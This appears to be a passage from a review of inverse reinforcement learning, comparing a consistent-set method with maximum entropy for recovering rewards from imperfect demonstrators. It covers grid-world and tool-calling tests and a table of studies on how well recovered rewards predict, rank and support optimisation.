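The method keeps only the rewards that satisfy this condition for every demonstrator, so adding a demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it. A constant reward always remains, as it did for Ng and Russell. Kim and colleagues therefore pick the reward in the set that, on average, most favours the demonstrators over a policy known to be bad.

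Maximum entropy treats errors as random noise around the best choice, so the best action is always the most frequent one in its model. If most demonstrators make the same mistake, the method infers that the mistaken action is better. Suppose A is the right choice, B is wrong, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. One demonstrator chooses A 90% of the time, so their average reward is at most 0.1 below the best possible. Ten others always choose B, and their average reward may be as much as 1 below it. Together the demonstrators choose A only 8% of the time, so maximum entropy with one temperature for everyone infers that B is better.

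The consistent set largely avoids this error. If B were better by $g$, the good demonstrator would fall short by $0.9g$, so $g$ can be at most 0.11. Giving the ten bad demonstrators a higher temperature would reduce their influence on the maximum-entropy estimate, but Kim and colleagues prove that for any fixed temperatures, enough bad demonstrators will still outweigh the good one.

The test used a grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. It measured how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the recovered reward, so 0 was ideal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043 with the consistent-set method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with maximum entropy.

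In a second test, a language model scored solutions to arithmetic problems that required a chain of one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "multiply". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. A step that needed multiplication therefore had "multiply" in one demonstration and "unknown" in four, so maximum entropy would favour "unknown". If the 80% of answers that were wrong had instead been split evenly among eight names, each would have appeared 10% of the time, and maximum entropy would still have favoured "multiply", at 20%. The noise assumption is therefore much safer when demonstrators make different mistakes than when they share one.

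The next test was whether the recovered reward scored a fully correct solution above one with a single wrong tool. The consistent-set method's reward did so 70% of the time on average, rising from 64% with one demonstrator to 75% with five. The maximum-entropy reward did so 32% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

Shared mistakes can't fully explain that low score. The wrong tool in the test was a real tool, such as "add" where the problem needed "multiply", and no demonstrator made that error. With all five demonstrators, a reward that followed the frequencies would still score the correct solution higher. The comparison was also uneven, because the consistent-set method received an example of a bad solution for each problem and maximum entropy did not. The grid and the two-choice example are better evidence against the noise assumption.

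### Which tests the rewards pass

| Study | Prediction | Ranking | Optimisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joselowitz and colleagues | Not tested separately | Partly: 72% agreement with the true reward | Passes for the 70M model; little to recover for the 410M model |
| Patel and colleagues | Passes | Partly: the best predictor is far from the true reward | Partly: 6% toxic, against 4% with the true reward |
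| Beigi and colleagues | Not tested separately | Passes | Passes at the original training settings |
| Bou, Patel and colleagues | Partly: about 75% accuracy | Passes for toxic against non-toxic text (AUC 0.83) | Fails after one round, passes after two or more |
| Kim and colleagues | Not tested | Partly: 70% on solutions with one error | No language model trained on the reward |

A reward can pass the optimisation test and still fail the ranking test. During training, the reward needs to be right only about the outputs the model produces, and a crude reward can be enough to remove most toxic words. The same reward may be badly wrong about outputs the model would produce only with longer training or on different prompts.
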